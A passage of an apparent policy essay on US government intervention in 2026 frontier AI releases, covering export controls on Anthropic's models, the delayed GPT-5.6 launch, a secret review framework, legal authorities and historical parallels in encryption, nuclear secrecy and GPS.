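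The company also began work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of a bypass. They propose rating a bypass by how much ability an attacker gains, how many different tasks it works for, how much effort an attack takes and how easily others could find it. On Anthropic's evidence, the bypass that led to the June order would score very low for ability gained. With an agreed scale, officials could have compared that bypass with known problems in other models before deciding whether to act.

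The American government withdrew a product used worldwide, on evidence that many specialists thought weak, and let it return after 19 days. On the day the controls ended, CIA Director John Ratcliffe compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons. A government can therefore regard AI as having enormous military importance and still allow general release, which counts against the argument that governments would keep AGI to themselves.

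### OpenAI's GPT-5.6

The government intervened before the launch of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. The Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office made the requests. A source told Axios that officials acted because the model had "Mythos-like" ability and they wanted to be sure its safeguards were adequate. OpenAI had been showing officials its work since before the order against Anthropic.

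OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone on 26 June. Instead it began a preview with about 20 customers whose names it had shared with the government. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company reported that the most capable version, Sol, was competitive with Mythos Preview on one test of hacking ability. In trials on the web browsers Chromium and Firefox, Sol found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI therefore placed Sol below "Critical", the highest cyber risk level in its own safety policy, but the government was still willing to delay the model's public release.

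The company called its cooperation voluntary, and Fortune (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic's situation. But the company complained that the process kept the best tools from defenders and ordinary users, and said it should not become "the long-term default".

CAISI evaluated GPT-5.6, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described a "collaborative back and forth" in which federal reviewers raised concerns and OpenAI resolved them. The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July, and OpenAI released the model to the public the next day, 13 days later than it had planned.

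Anthropic's customers lost a model they had already begun to use. OpenAI avoided this by contacting officials early, but the public still had to wait for OpenAI's model.

### Government-approved partners

General release resumed in July, but the government remained involved in decisions about models with fewer safeguards. When GPT-5.6 reached the public on 9 July, only a narrow set of American organisations had access to Mythos 5. Anthropic was still negotiating to include its other domestic and foreign partners. The company had never intended to sell Mythos 5 to everyone, but it had chosen those partners itself before the June order.

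On 18 July Constantin, citing CNBC, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI now needed government approval for the partner lists in their early-access programmes for defenders, Project Glasswing and Daybreak. The government's own programme for this was called Gold Eagle. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed. The executive order had said officials and developers would select partners together. If CNBC's sources were right, officials had gained a veto over the selection within seven weeks of the order.

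These restrictions affected far fewer people than the withdrawal of Fable 5, but they lasted longer. Foreign partners were in the weakest position because the government had restored Mythos 5 to American organisations first. Some European lawmakers called Washington's ability to cut off access a "kill switch" and argued that the European Union needed its own AI.

### A framework that the public cannot read

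The agencies finished the review framework by the 1 August deadline. An official confirmed this to CBS News but did not describe the contents (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House also would not disclose who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). On 4 August officials went through it with leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. The White House had no plans to publish it (Forlini, 2026, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

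This arrangement favours companies that attended the meeting. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported unhappiness among smaller laboratories. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that officials had left most open-source developers out of the preview, and that by September a coalition from the left and right was demanding that the rules be published. A small developer that has not read the rules cannot tell whether its next model will need a review or how long to allow for one.

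There is a reasonable case for keeping the tests themselves secret. If they were published, foreign governments would learn which hacking abilities American agencies worry about most, and a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold. But officials could separately publish time limits, grounds for refusing a partner and a way to appeal without creating either risk.

*Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reported that the advocacy group Protect Democracy criticised the secrecy and that a lawsuit against federal agencies followed. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. It remained so on 13 October, when Conner listed what outsiders still did not know: which models it covered, who had read it, and whether it prevented companies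 from sharing models with foreign governments.

### The autumn releases

On 1 September Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to the public but limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Two days later OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated "Critical" for cyber ability. With suitable tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

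OpenAI had already delayed Astra to add more safety tests. It gave the model first to organisations in its Daybreak programme and promised it to paying ChatGPT users and outside developers within days. It reserved the most powerful cyber abilities for a small group of trusted testers. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) explains that businesses got access first so that they could address vulnerabilities.

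The government's part in this launch is unclear. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes internal and external tests of the safeguards but does not mention a government review. That is only weak evidence that no review took place, because the order provides for confidentiality. That same month, the White House demanded to examine new American models before Britain's AI Security Institute did, which suggests that officials still expected to see them before release.

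OpenAI announced Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). If the company was right, the American government did not keep AGI from the public, which is the most direct evidence so far on whether a government would. Others may define AGI more strictly, but a company's claim to be close to AGI still did not lead officials to reserve its model for the state.

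Astra also reached the public quickly for a model that OpenAI considered more dangerous than GPT-5.6. Its stronger safeguards may have satisfied officials, or officials may have finished their review before the announcement. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without the framework.

There is also little public information about how officials reviewed the two leading models released in November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Both are publicly available, and Anthropic offers its model to individual subscribers, businesses and developers. Any review did not prevent general release, but it may have changed the safeguards or the launch date.

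### The September accord

On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed on a voluntary safety accord that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms for companies as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

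The accord had no deadlines until the companies met the administration's AI task force in early December. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, each company agreed by 31 December to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

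These commitments concern how companies manage their models, so they do not give the government a new way to block a release. An auditor who finds poor controls could still persuade a board to delay a launch, and internal controls also matter for models that a company never releases. But the companies choose and pay their auditors, and the accord is voluntary. In September, the administration's public policy was to let companies supervise themselves, while its rules for reviewing new models remained secret.

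### De facto licensing or short delays?

Some critics believe that the United States now has a de facto licensing system for frontier models. The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, published *What Should Be Done* (2026) on the day OpenAI began its limited preview. Its author had argued when Trump signed the order that the voluntary programme was really involuntary, and saw the treatment of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 as confirmation.

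The left-leaning Center for American Progress reached the same conclusion in Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Conner concedes that no single step amounts to licensing. He argues that the steps together do, because officials set the standard, decide who gets a model early and approve the date of general release, and every company has seen what happened to Anthropic. Conner accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, but he objects to officials doing so in secret and without legislation, which could let them favour friendly companies.

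Officials may instead have delayed a few unusually capable models while companies fixed their safeguards or proved that they worked. Axios' source gave this explanation for GPT-5.6, and the length of the delays supports it.

| Model | General release the company planned | What held it up | Lasting general release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 9 June | The Commerce order of 12 June | 1 July, after 19 days offline |
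| GPT-5.6 | 26 June | A White House request | 9 July, 13 days late |
| GPT-6 Astra | Earlier than September | OpenAI's own additional tests; any government role is unknown | September, within days of the first access for businesses |

The safeguards explanation fits OpenAI better than Anthropic. If Anthropic's tests are right, the new classifier blocked a technique that gave attackers only what they could get elsewhere, so blocking it did little for security. Anthropic's promises to cooperate on future models were a larger change. According to Bove, when Lutnick announced the end of the controls, he wrote that the government had been working to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, which suggests that he expects a continuing say in what the company releases.

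The two readings are compatible because one concerns who decides and the other concerns what they have decided so far. The events of June and July support Conner on who decides. Anthropic could not restore its models until Commerce agreed, and OpenAI waited for approval that the executive order did not require. Axios' *AI+ Government* calls this a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions without clear rules. But officials approved general release within three weeks in both cases, which falls far short of keeping AGI for the state.

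The delays were short partly because companies could reduce the danger. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 had strong cyber abilities, and a filter can block many requests for attacks while leaving the model useful for other work. Software owners can also repair flaws during a delay, so each week makes the eventual release a little safer. Neither remedy would help with a system whose most valuable ability was also the dangerous one. Officials would then have to either allow the danger or refuse release for much longer. They could refuse without changing any published rule, and a company that disagreed would have to challenge them in court.

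## Whether governments have the legal power to restrict release

No American statute gives officials a general power to approve or refuse the release of an AI model, which would give a company that took them to court a large advantage. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) argues that the June executive order could not lawfully have made its review compulsory, because Trump did not invoke an existing statute and Congress had not passed a new one. Officials who want to compel a company have to adapt a law that Congress wrote for another purpose, as the Commerce Department did when it used export law against Anthropic.

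### The two grounds of the June letter

Commerce Secretary Lutnick's letter of 12 June cited section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before, according to the Miami Herald.

Lutnick also cited section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, Commerce's rules under the 2018 Act. The section lets Commerce require a licence when it finds an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. The requirement applies to a company once Commerce has informed the company of it.

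Commerce can impose a licence requirement on a single company through an "is-informed" letter, a confidential notice that particular exports now need a licence. The letter takes effect at once, without the public consultation that normally precedes a new regulation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce had regularly used such letters to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic was much broader. It required a licence for exports "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026).

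Those last words covered foreigners living in the United States, through a rule on "deemed exports". Under this rule, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country has exported it to that person's home country. Citizens and permanent residents are not foreign persons. Suppose a Canadian engineer on a work visa opens Fable 5 in a Chicago office. If that counts as a release, Anthropic has exported the model to Canada.

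Although the letter did not forbid Americans to use the models, they lost access because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreigners. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), a law firm's article, reports that Commerce gave the company 90 minutes to comply. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that when Commerce let Mythos 5 return to approved organisations, it also exempted their foreign employees. Anthropic could therefore serve those organisations without checking anyone's nationality.

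Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect users' citizenship and nationality. If it learns to verify them reliably, it could obey a similar order by cutting off only foreign nationals. Export law would then do little to help a government keep AGI from its own citizens.

The reasons in Lutnick's letter also did not match its scope. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services. But section 744.22 concerns specific countries, and the law firm considers it unprecedented to apply the section to every foreigner.

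Commerce may also have skipped a required procedure. In Representative Sam Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process in section 4817(b)(2)(B) before it put export controls on the models. If a court considered those steps mandatory, it could strike down the controls without deciding anything about AI.

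### Does using a model over the internet count as an export?

It is not obvious that Anthropic exports anything when Fable 5 answers a foreigner's question. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes three things that Commerce might try to control: the model's weights, its dangerous answers, and any access to the running model.

Model weights fit export law best, because they are the technology itself. But customers never receive the weights, so a control on them would affect only foreign employees who handle them. Rozenshtein warns that these employees could include researchers whom Anthropic needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

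Dangerous answers are a harder case. The regulations define "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce or use other items, and Rozenshtein suggests this arguably covers answers that help someone carry out a cyberattack. However, Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick's letter named the models, not any kind of answer. A control on answers would also still allow harmless uses, provided Anthropic's filters worked.

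For years, Commerce had taken the opposite position on access itself. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website, the department said that using software in the cloud is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. In a 2016 rule, it added that "potential access" to technology is not a release. Fable 5's users receive its answers but not its weights or source code.

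Commerce could reply that access lets a rival copy the model through distillation. Harvard Law Review compares this with object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. The deemed-export rule does not cover object code, even though engineers can sometimes recover source code from it. Distillation may be a more practical threat than this comparison suggests, since Anthropic has repeatedly warned that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories have extracted abilities from its models. But distillation takes a huge number of questions, so it would justify limiting suspiciously heavy users much better than banning every foreigner.

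Congress has considered giving the Commerce Department clear authority over remote access to controlled technology. The Remote Access Security Act would let the department regulate a foreign person's use of such technology over a network if that use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The bill's sponsor, Mike Lawler, told the House that under current law "physical export controls do not apply to remote access of items" (Congressional Record, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access*, 2026). In late June, the advocacy group FDD Action was still campaigning for it to become law (*H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act*, 2026).

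Mayer Brown treats the bill as evidence that Commerce does not yet have this power. This evidence is persuasive but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a law to settle doubt about existing law. The bill's Senate sponsors said only that the 2018 Act does not "explicitly" address remote access (Office of Sen. Dave McCormick, 2025). Even if Congress passed the bill, it would apply only to foreign persons.

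Export law probably gives governments the least power over models with open weights. The regulations exempt software already in wide circulation, and Harvard Law Review considers this a plausible defence for Anthropic. A developer that had published its weights would have a better claim to the exemption, since anyone could download them.

### The Legion lawsuit

Legion LegalTech sued the federal government in Washington on 23 June. The American company had built its legal software on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada. It said the shutdown had done "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm to its business, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Legion asked the court to cancel the order, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the 2018 Act. It also argued that federal law protects the model and its answers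 as "informational materials".

No judge ruled on these arguments, because Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored international access, and Anthropic did not challenge the letter in court itself. Commerce's reading of export law therefore remains untested in court, and the department could use it again. In Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, one of Legion's lawyers says every company building on American AI still faces "the same threat of arbitrary disruption".

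Section 4821 of the 2018 Act also limits future challenges by exempting export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute people normally use to challenge federal agencies. A challenger therefore has to show that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, which is harder than showing that a decision was unreasonable.

### Other existing powers

The government has several other laws it could try, but Congress did not design any of them to keep a product from the public.

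| Power | What triggers it | What it can forbid | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | A president declares an emergency over a foreign threat | Transactions in which foreigners have an interest | Anyone under US jurisdiction who deals with those foreigners |
| Defense Production Act | A president decides that national defence requires it | Serving other customers ahead of the government | Companies that control the goods, services or facilities |
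| Invention Secrecy Act | Someone applies for a patent, and an agency decides that publication would harm national security | Disclosing the invention | The applicant and others who know of the order |
| Supply-chain-risk designation | The Pentagon decides that a supplier is a security risk | Using the supplier's products in defence work | The Pentagon and its contractors |

Emergency economic powers cover online services more clearly than export rules do. Harvard Law Review notes that the Treasury's sanctions on Russia already extend to certain cloud-based services. But the Berman Amendment bars the government from using these powers to control informational materials, and much of what a language model produces is text. An existing emergency order on foreign threats to information technology would not help much, because it was meant to control imports. A president could declare a new emergency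 but would still have to overcome the Berman Amendment, and the order would apply only to dealings with foreigners.

The Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War, could give the government priority over other customers for a laboratory's computing capacity. If capacity were scarce, the public might have much less access to a new model. But the Act does not expressly let a president ban a product for being dangerous. The Biden administration used it in 2023 to make developers report on their largest training runs, but this did not give officials the power to block a release.

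Patent secrecy orders are easy to avoid. A laboratory that keeps its methods as trade secrets never files the application that would trigger one. Even if it did file, it could sell access to a finished model without disclosing how the model works.

The Pentagon's supply-chain-risk label for Anthropic is an example of procurement pressure. In August, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had illegally punished the company for its criticism (Huamani 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). A divided appeals panel in Washington then upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude in a separate and narrower case (Law360, *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*). Anthropic has asked that court to reconsider.

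Anthropic lost defence business because of the label but could still sell Claude to everyone else. Procurement pressure can therefore restrict release only if a company gives in to protect its contracts. The appeals ruling may matter more, because judges who accept the Pentagon's view of a security risk might also accept the Commerce Department's, although they would still have to decide whether access to a model counts as an export.

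### The free-speech objection

Even a clear statute would have to comply with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues that the level of protection depends on which part of an AI system the government restricts.

Code has the strongest claim to protection as speech. In the 1990s, American law treated strong encryption as a munition, and Daniel Bernstein needed a licence to publish Snuffle, an encryption program he had written as an academic project. In *Bernstein v. United States*, he argued that this stopped him from teaching his own work or discussing it at conferences. A district court decided in 1996 that source code is speech. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, also ruled for him, reasoning that programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another.

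*Bernstein* offers AI companies limited help. The panel's ruling did not cover object code. The Ninth Circuit then withdrew the decision so that more judges could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its encryption rules before they did. Mark and Scher stress that the case is not binding and that later courts have considered how far a program is a working tool as well as a means of expression.

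Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably does not protect model weights. Weights resemble object code, since they are numbers that make a machine work and people can't read them as an argument or an explanation. The First Amendment probably does protect the algorithms and research behind the model, so a government could have more trouble suppressing a paper about a training method than stopping the release of the weights it produced.

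A model's outputs are protected for the sake of the people who use it. Mark and Scher think the model has no speech rights of its own, but that a person who writes with its help probably has the same rights as any other writer. A rule banning answers on a political subject would therefore be much harder to defend than one banning working attack code.

Restricting access to a service could be a prior restraint, which is a requirement to get the government's permission before speaking. Courts are most hostile to direct bans on publication. Mark and Scher count secrecy orders on AI research as such bans and say the government would have to prove a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. They expect courts to tolerate a licensing system for models more readily if it has procedural safeguards. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required a quick decision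 and prompt review by a judge.

Lutnick's letter applied "until further notice". If a court decided that access to Fable 5 was protected speech, such an open-ended order would be much more vulnerable than a statute with deadlines and a right of appeal. Congress could therefore probably require approval for dangerous models without violating the First Amendment, as long as the process is fast and fair.

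### What the bills before Congress would allow

Mark and Scher conclude that a licensing system would need new legislation, because the Supreme Court expects Congress to authorise major policies explicitly. Members of both parties introduced two relevant bills on 23 July 2026.

The FRONTIER Act, sponsored by Jay Obernolte, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or limit a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage, according to PolicyRisk's *FRONTIER Act*. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the detailed rules and license independent organisations to check developers' work, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

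The bill would also give officials much more information. Developers would have to report critical safety incidents, such as the theft of weights or a loss of control over a model, within 72 hours. The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* says that the government would "see a lot, but still only act on large events".

The AI Kill Switch Act, sponsored by Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require developers of the most powerful models to keep the technical ability to slow them down, suspend them or shut them off, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order developers to use it. Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* reports that the bill covers companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue and sets penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying a shutdown order.

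Sources differ on when the department can act. Tom's Hardware says that a deployed model must first cause catastrophic harm, while the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026) refers to systems that "could cause" such harm. Under the first description, the department could withdraw a model but could not prevent its launch.

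Unlike export law, both bills would apply to Americans' access as well as foreigners'. But both concern catastrophic harm, so neither would let officials withhold a system merely because it gave the country an advantage. For example, a harmless system for designing materials and machines would stay on sale. The bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027.

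The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) proposes stricter conditions for emergency orders. The government would have to make a written finding of broad, ongoing harm and send it to congressional committees within 48 hours. The order would expire after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence. The think tank also wants export officials to act only on a written finding by CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body. It acknowledges that companies may stop volunteering information to CAISI if their disclosures can lead to a shutdown.

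### Legal power and practical leverage

In June 2026 the government imposed export controls on Anthropic and kept them in place for 18 days without having to prove that it had the legal power. Legion sued on the eleventh day, but Commerce lifted the controls before a judge ruled. By comparison, Anthropic sued the Pentagon in March and was still waiting in August for Judge Lin's ruling that the measures it was challenging were illegal. A judge can suspend an order sooner, but a company cannot count on that, and the letter to Anthropic threatened criminal penalties if it disobeyed in the meantime.

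A company also has to think about its next model, which the same officials may want to review. HSF Kramer concludes from Anthropic's experience that cooperation may bring faster and better results than a lawsuit. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 without receiving an order. Large companies may even benefit from the arrangement. Just Security argues that a circle of government-approved "trusted partners" would help them keep out competitors.

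This leverage is strongest for short delays, which cost a company less than a long court case would. A ban lasting years would threaten the company's survival, giving it a strong reason to sue and enough time to get a ruling. A government that wanted to withhold AGI from its own citizens for that long would probably need a new law, unless the company also preferred to keep its system private.

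## Whether a restriction can hold

A new law could let officials order a company to withhold a model for years, but it would not bind anyone who built something similar abroad. The United States has tried several times to keep a technology from foreigners or the general public, with very different results. Its limits on encryption collapsed, and it stopped degrading the civilian signal of its satellite navigation system, GPS, after only ten years. However, its limits on nuclear weapons have helped slow their spread for eight decades.

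### Encryption

In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a way for two strangers to agree on a secret key over a line that others are listening to. In 1977 researchers at MIT developed RSA, a practical cipher built on the same idea. That summer an NSA employee warned the engineers' association IEEE that publishing such work might break arms-export rules. In 1978 the government imposed secrecy orders on two inventors who had applied for patents on encryption devices, then lifted them after protests. From the early 1980s the NSA only asked researchers to show it their papers before publication.

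Britain tried to keep public-key cryptography secret and failed. Mathematicians at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, worked out the main ideas between 1970 and 1974, and the agency did not reveal this until 1997. American academics independently found the same ideas within a few years of GCHQ.

Controls on exports lasted longer. From 1992 companies could easily export mass-market encryption software only if its keys were 40 bits or shorter. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, few enough for computers to try them all. In 1995 a French researcher broke a 40-bit key from the Netscape web browser in eight days. Netscape sold Americans a version with 128-bit keys, but a foreign bank had to accept the weak version or buy from someone else. By 1999 researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States.

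People also used free software to get around the export controls. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a program for encrypting email, and copies soon reached other countries. MIT Press later printed its source code as a book, which foreigners could buy and scan. Daniel Bernstein's lawsuit added legal pressure. But online commerce probably did more to end the controls, since every business that took card payments online needed strong encryption and American software companies feared losing those customers. In January 2000 the government let companies export retail encryption products with keys of any length after a single technical review.

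In 2015, researchers found that many websites still accepted weak export-grade keys, so an attacker could trick some modern browsers into using one.

### Nuclear weapons

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 went much further than the encryption rules. It created a category called "Restricted Data", which covers the design of nuclear weapons and the production of the material inside them. Lawyers call this information "born secret" because it is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out without seeing a government document.

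The government tested this rule, one of the strictest secrecy laws in American history, in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist, had used open sources and interviews to piece together how a hydrogen bomb works, and *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, planned to print his article. In March a federal judge forbade publication. In September a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter by another amateur, Charles Hansen, that covered much of the same ground. The government dropped its case, and the magazine ran the article in its November issue, after a delay of about six months.

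Publication did not lead to a rush of new hydrogen bombs, because knowing how a bomb works is a small part of building one. In the 1960s the Livermore weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design an atomic bomb from public information, and they produced a credible design in about three years. They could not have produced the fissile material. The International Atomic Energy Agency assumes that a first bomb takes about 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The plants that make these materials are expensive and hard to hide. Those plants accounted for more than 80% of the Manhattan Project's budget, while the Los Alamos laboratory, which designed the bombs, accounted for about 4%.

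In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them now. The number stayed low in large part because of treaties and American promises to defend allies, but inspectors can enforce a treaty only because they have something physical to inspect.

### GPS

The US military built and still controls the GPS satellites. From 1990 it degraded the civilian signal with a deliberate error, called Selective Availability, that military receivers could remove. Officially, civilian receivers were accurate to within 100 metres 95% of the time. President Clinton had the error switched off at the start of May 2000. At one fixed receiver, 95% of readings were within 45 metres of the true position before the change and within 6.3 metres after it.

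The restriction on GPS was hard to keep even though a single owner controlled every satellite. Users learned to cancel the deliberate error in the civilian signal. A ground station that knows its own position can measure the signal's error and broadcast a correction to nearby receivers. The US Coast Guard ran a network of these stations for ships, removing an error that another part of the government had added. The military itself suspended the error during the Gulf War, when it was short of military receivers and troops were using civilian ones. By 2000 Russia had a rival system without a deliberate error, and Europe was planning another.

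The military still encrypts a separate GPS signal for its own use and can jam the civilian one in a war zone. The encryption has outlasted Selective Availability by a quarter of a century, probably because the civilian signal is good enough that few people want the military one.

| | Encryption | Nuclear weapons | Civilian GPS signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical bottleneck | None, since software copies at almost no cost | Plutonium and enriched uranium | Satellites |
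| Independent discovery | GCHQ and American academics found the same methods | Outsiders worked out bomb designs | Users worked out how to correct the error |
| Commercial demand | Very large once people shopped online | Large for reactors, none for bombs | Large, from shipping, surveying and aviation |
| Producers | Hundreds of companies in dozens of countries | A few states | The United States, with Russia as a weaker rival |

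In all of these cases, others discovered the idea independently, so hiding an idea seldom works for long. The nuclear restriction lasted because knowing the idea was not enough to make the product and no company wanted to sell it. GPS also had a physical bottleneck, but commercial demand made the restriction costly and users could work around it cheaply.

### How frontier AI compares

Training AI has a much larger physical bottleneck than using it. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) explains that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 advanced chips to train, while a cluster of a few chips can run it. A small number of factories make nearly all of these chips. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Training therefore depends on specialized equipment, as making plutonium does, but once a model's weights are public, people can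 copy and share them as they did the encryption software PGP.

A company that keeps its model weights private needs chips to serve every customer. Leicht argues in *Cut Off* that AI therefore differs from ordinary software, which costs almost nothing to supply to one more user. When chips are scarce, serving foreign customers leaves less capacity for domestic ones. Scarcity can limit access to the best models even if no government wants to restrict it, and a government that does want to can use scarcity as an excuse.

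AI companies are already making the same discoveries independently. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They don't consider the findings an immediate threat to the public, and a newer set of encryption standards is unaffected. But both are moving their own systems to those standards by mid-2027, years earlier than planned, and they point out that "American labs are not the only research labs". If two companies could find the weaknesses within months of each other, a third may do so without telling anyone.

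Demand for AI is far greater than it was for encryption or GPS receivers, and customers have other suppliers. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading American companies against dozens of strong Chinese developers. In July one of these developers, Moonshot, released Kimi K3 and announced that it would publish the weights. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 in tests of programming web pages and other user interfaces. The model also ranked above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 for text and cost 40% less.

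AI is easier to restrict than encryption but harder to restrict than nuclear technology. A government can control who trains the largest models much more easily than it could control who wrote ciphers. However, many companies want to sell AI, and some give it away.

### Why a given capability becomes cheaper

Even a government that controlled the largest training runs would have to deal with falling costs. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe a model's performance *p* as a function of the money *i* that a developer spends on computation:

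*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

The function *f*ₕ converts dollars into computing operations and improves as chips get cheaper. The function *f*ₐ converts operations into performance and improves as researchers find better algorithms. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021.

These improvements lower the cost of reaching a given level of performance, so more people can afford it (the access effect). They also increase the performance that a given budget buys, so developers with large budgets advance at the same time (the performance effect).

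An invented example shows both. Suppose that every tenfold increase in spending adds 10 points to a model's score, and that progress in chips and algorithms cuts the cost of reaching any given score tenfold each year. Three developers keep their budgets constant.

| Year | Laboratory spending $1 billion | Company spending $10 million | Research group spending $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 90 | 70 | 60 |
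| 2031 | 100 | 80 | 70 |
| 2032 | 110 | 90 | 80 |
| 2033 | 120 | 100 | 90 |

Suppose a model that scores 90 can break into well-protected computer systems. Only the laboratory can build one in 2030, but through the access effect the company can build one in 2032 and the research group in 2033. The performance effect adds 10 points a year to every column, so the laboratory stays 20 points ahead of the company.

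A government that restricted the laboratory's 2030 model would therefore keep that level of ability from everyone else for only two years. It could keep the laboratory's best model from the public for much longer, because the laboratory builds a better one each year.

Pilz and colleagues point out that, in practice, large developers have raised their spending much faster than small ones, which widens the lead. In the example, a laboratory that spent $10 billion in 2031 would score 110 instead of 100, but the company would still reach 90 in 2032. Secrecy could delay the company, because it would have to find the better algorithms itself. If the laboratory's weights were stolen or published, the company would have the ability at once.

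A lead also stops mattering once extra performance is no longer useful. If a model that scores 90 can already break a certain cipher, a score of 120 doesn't help with that task. But in a contest, even a small lead can matter a great deal. A trading firm with a slightly faster model may take most of the profit, and an army may also value a slightly better model. Governments that want to keep an advantage therefore have a reason to restrict the newest model even when older ones are widely available.

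### How far behind the followers are

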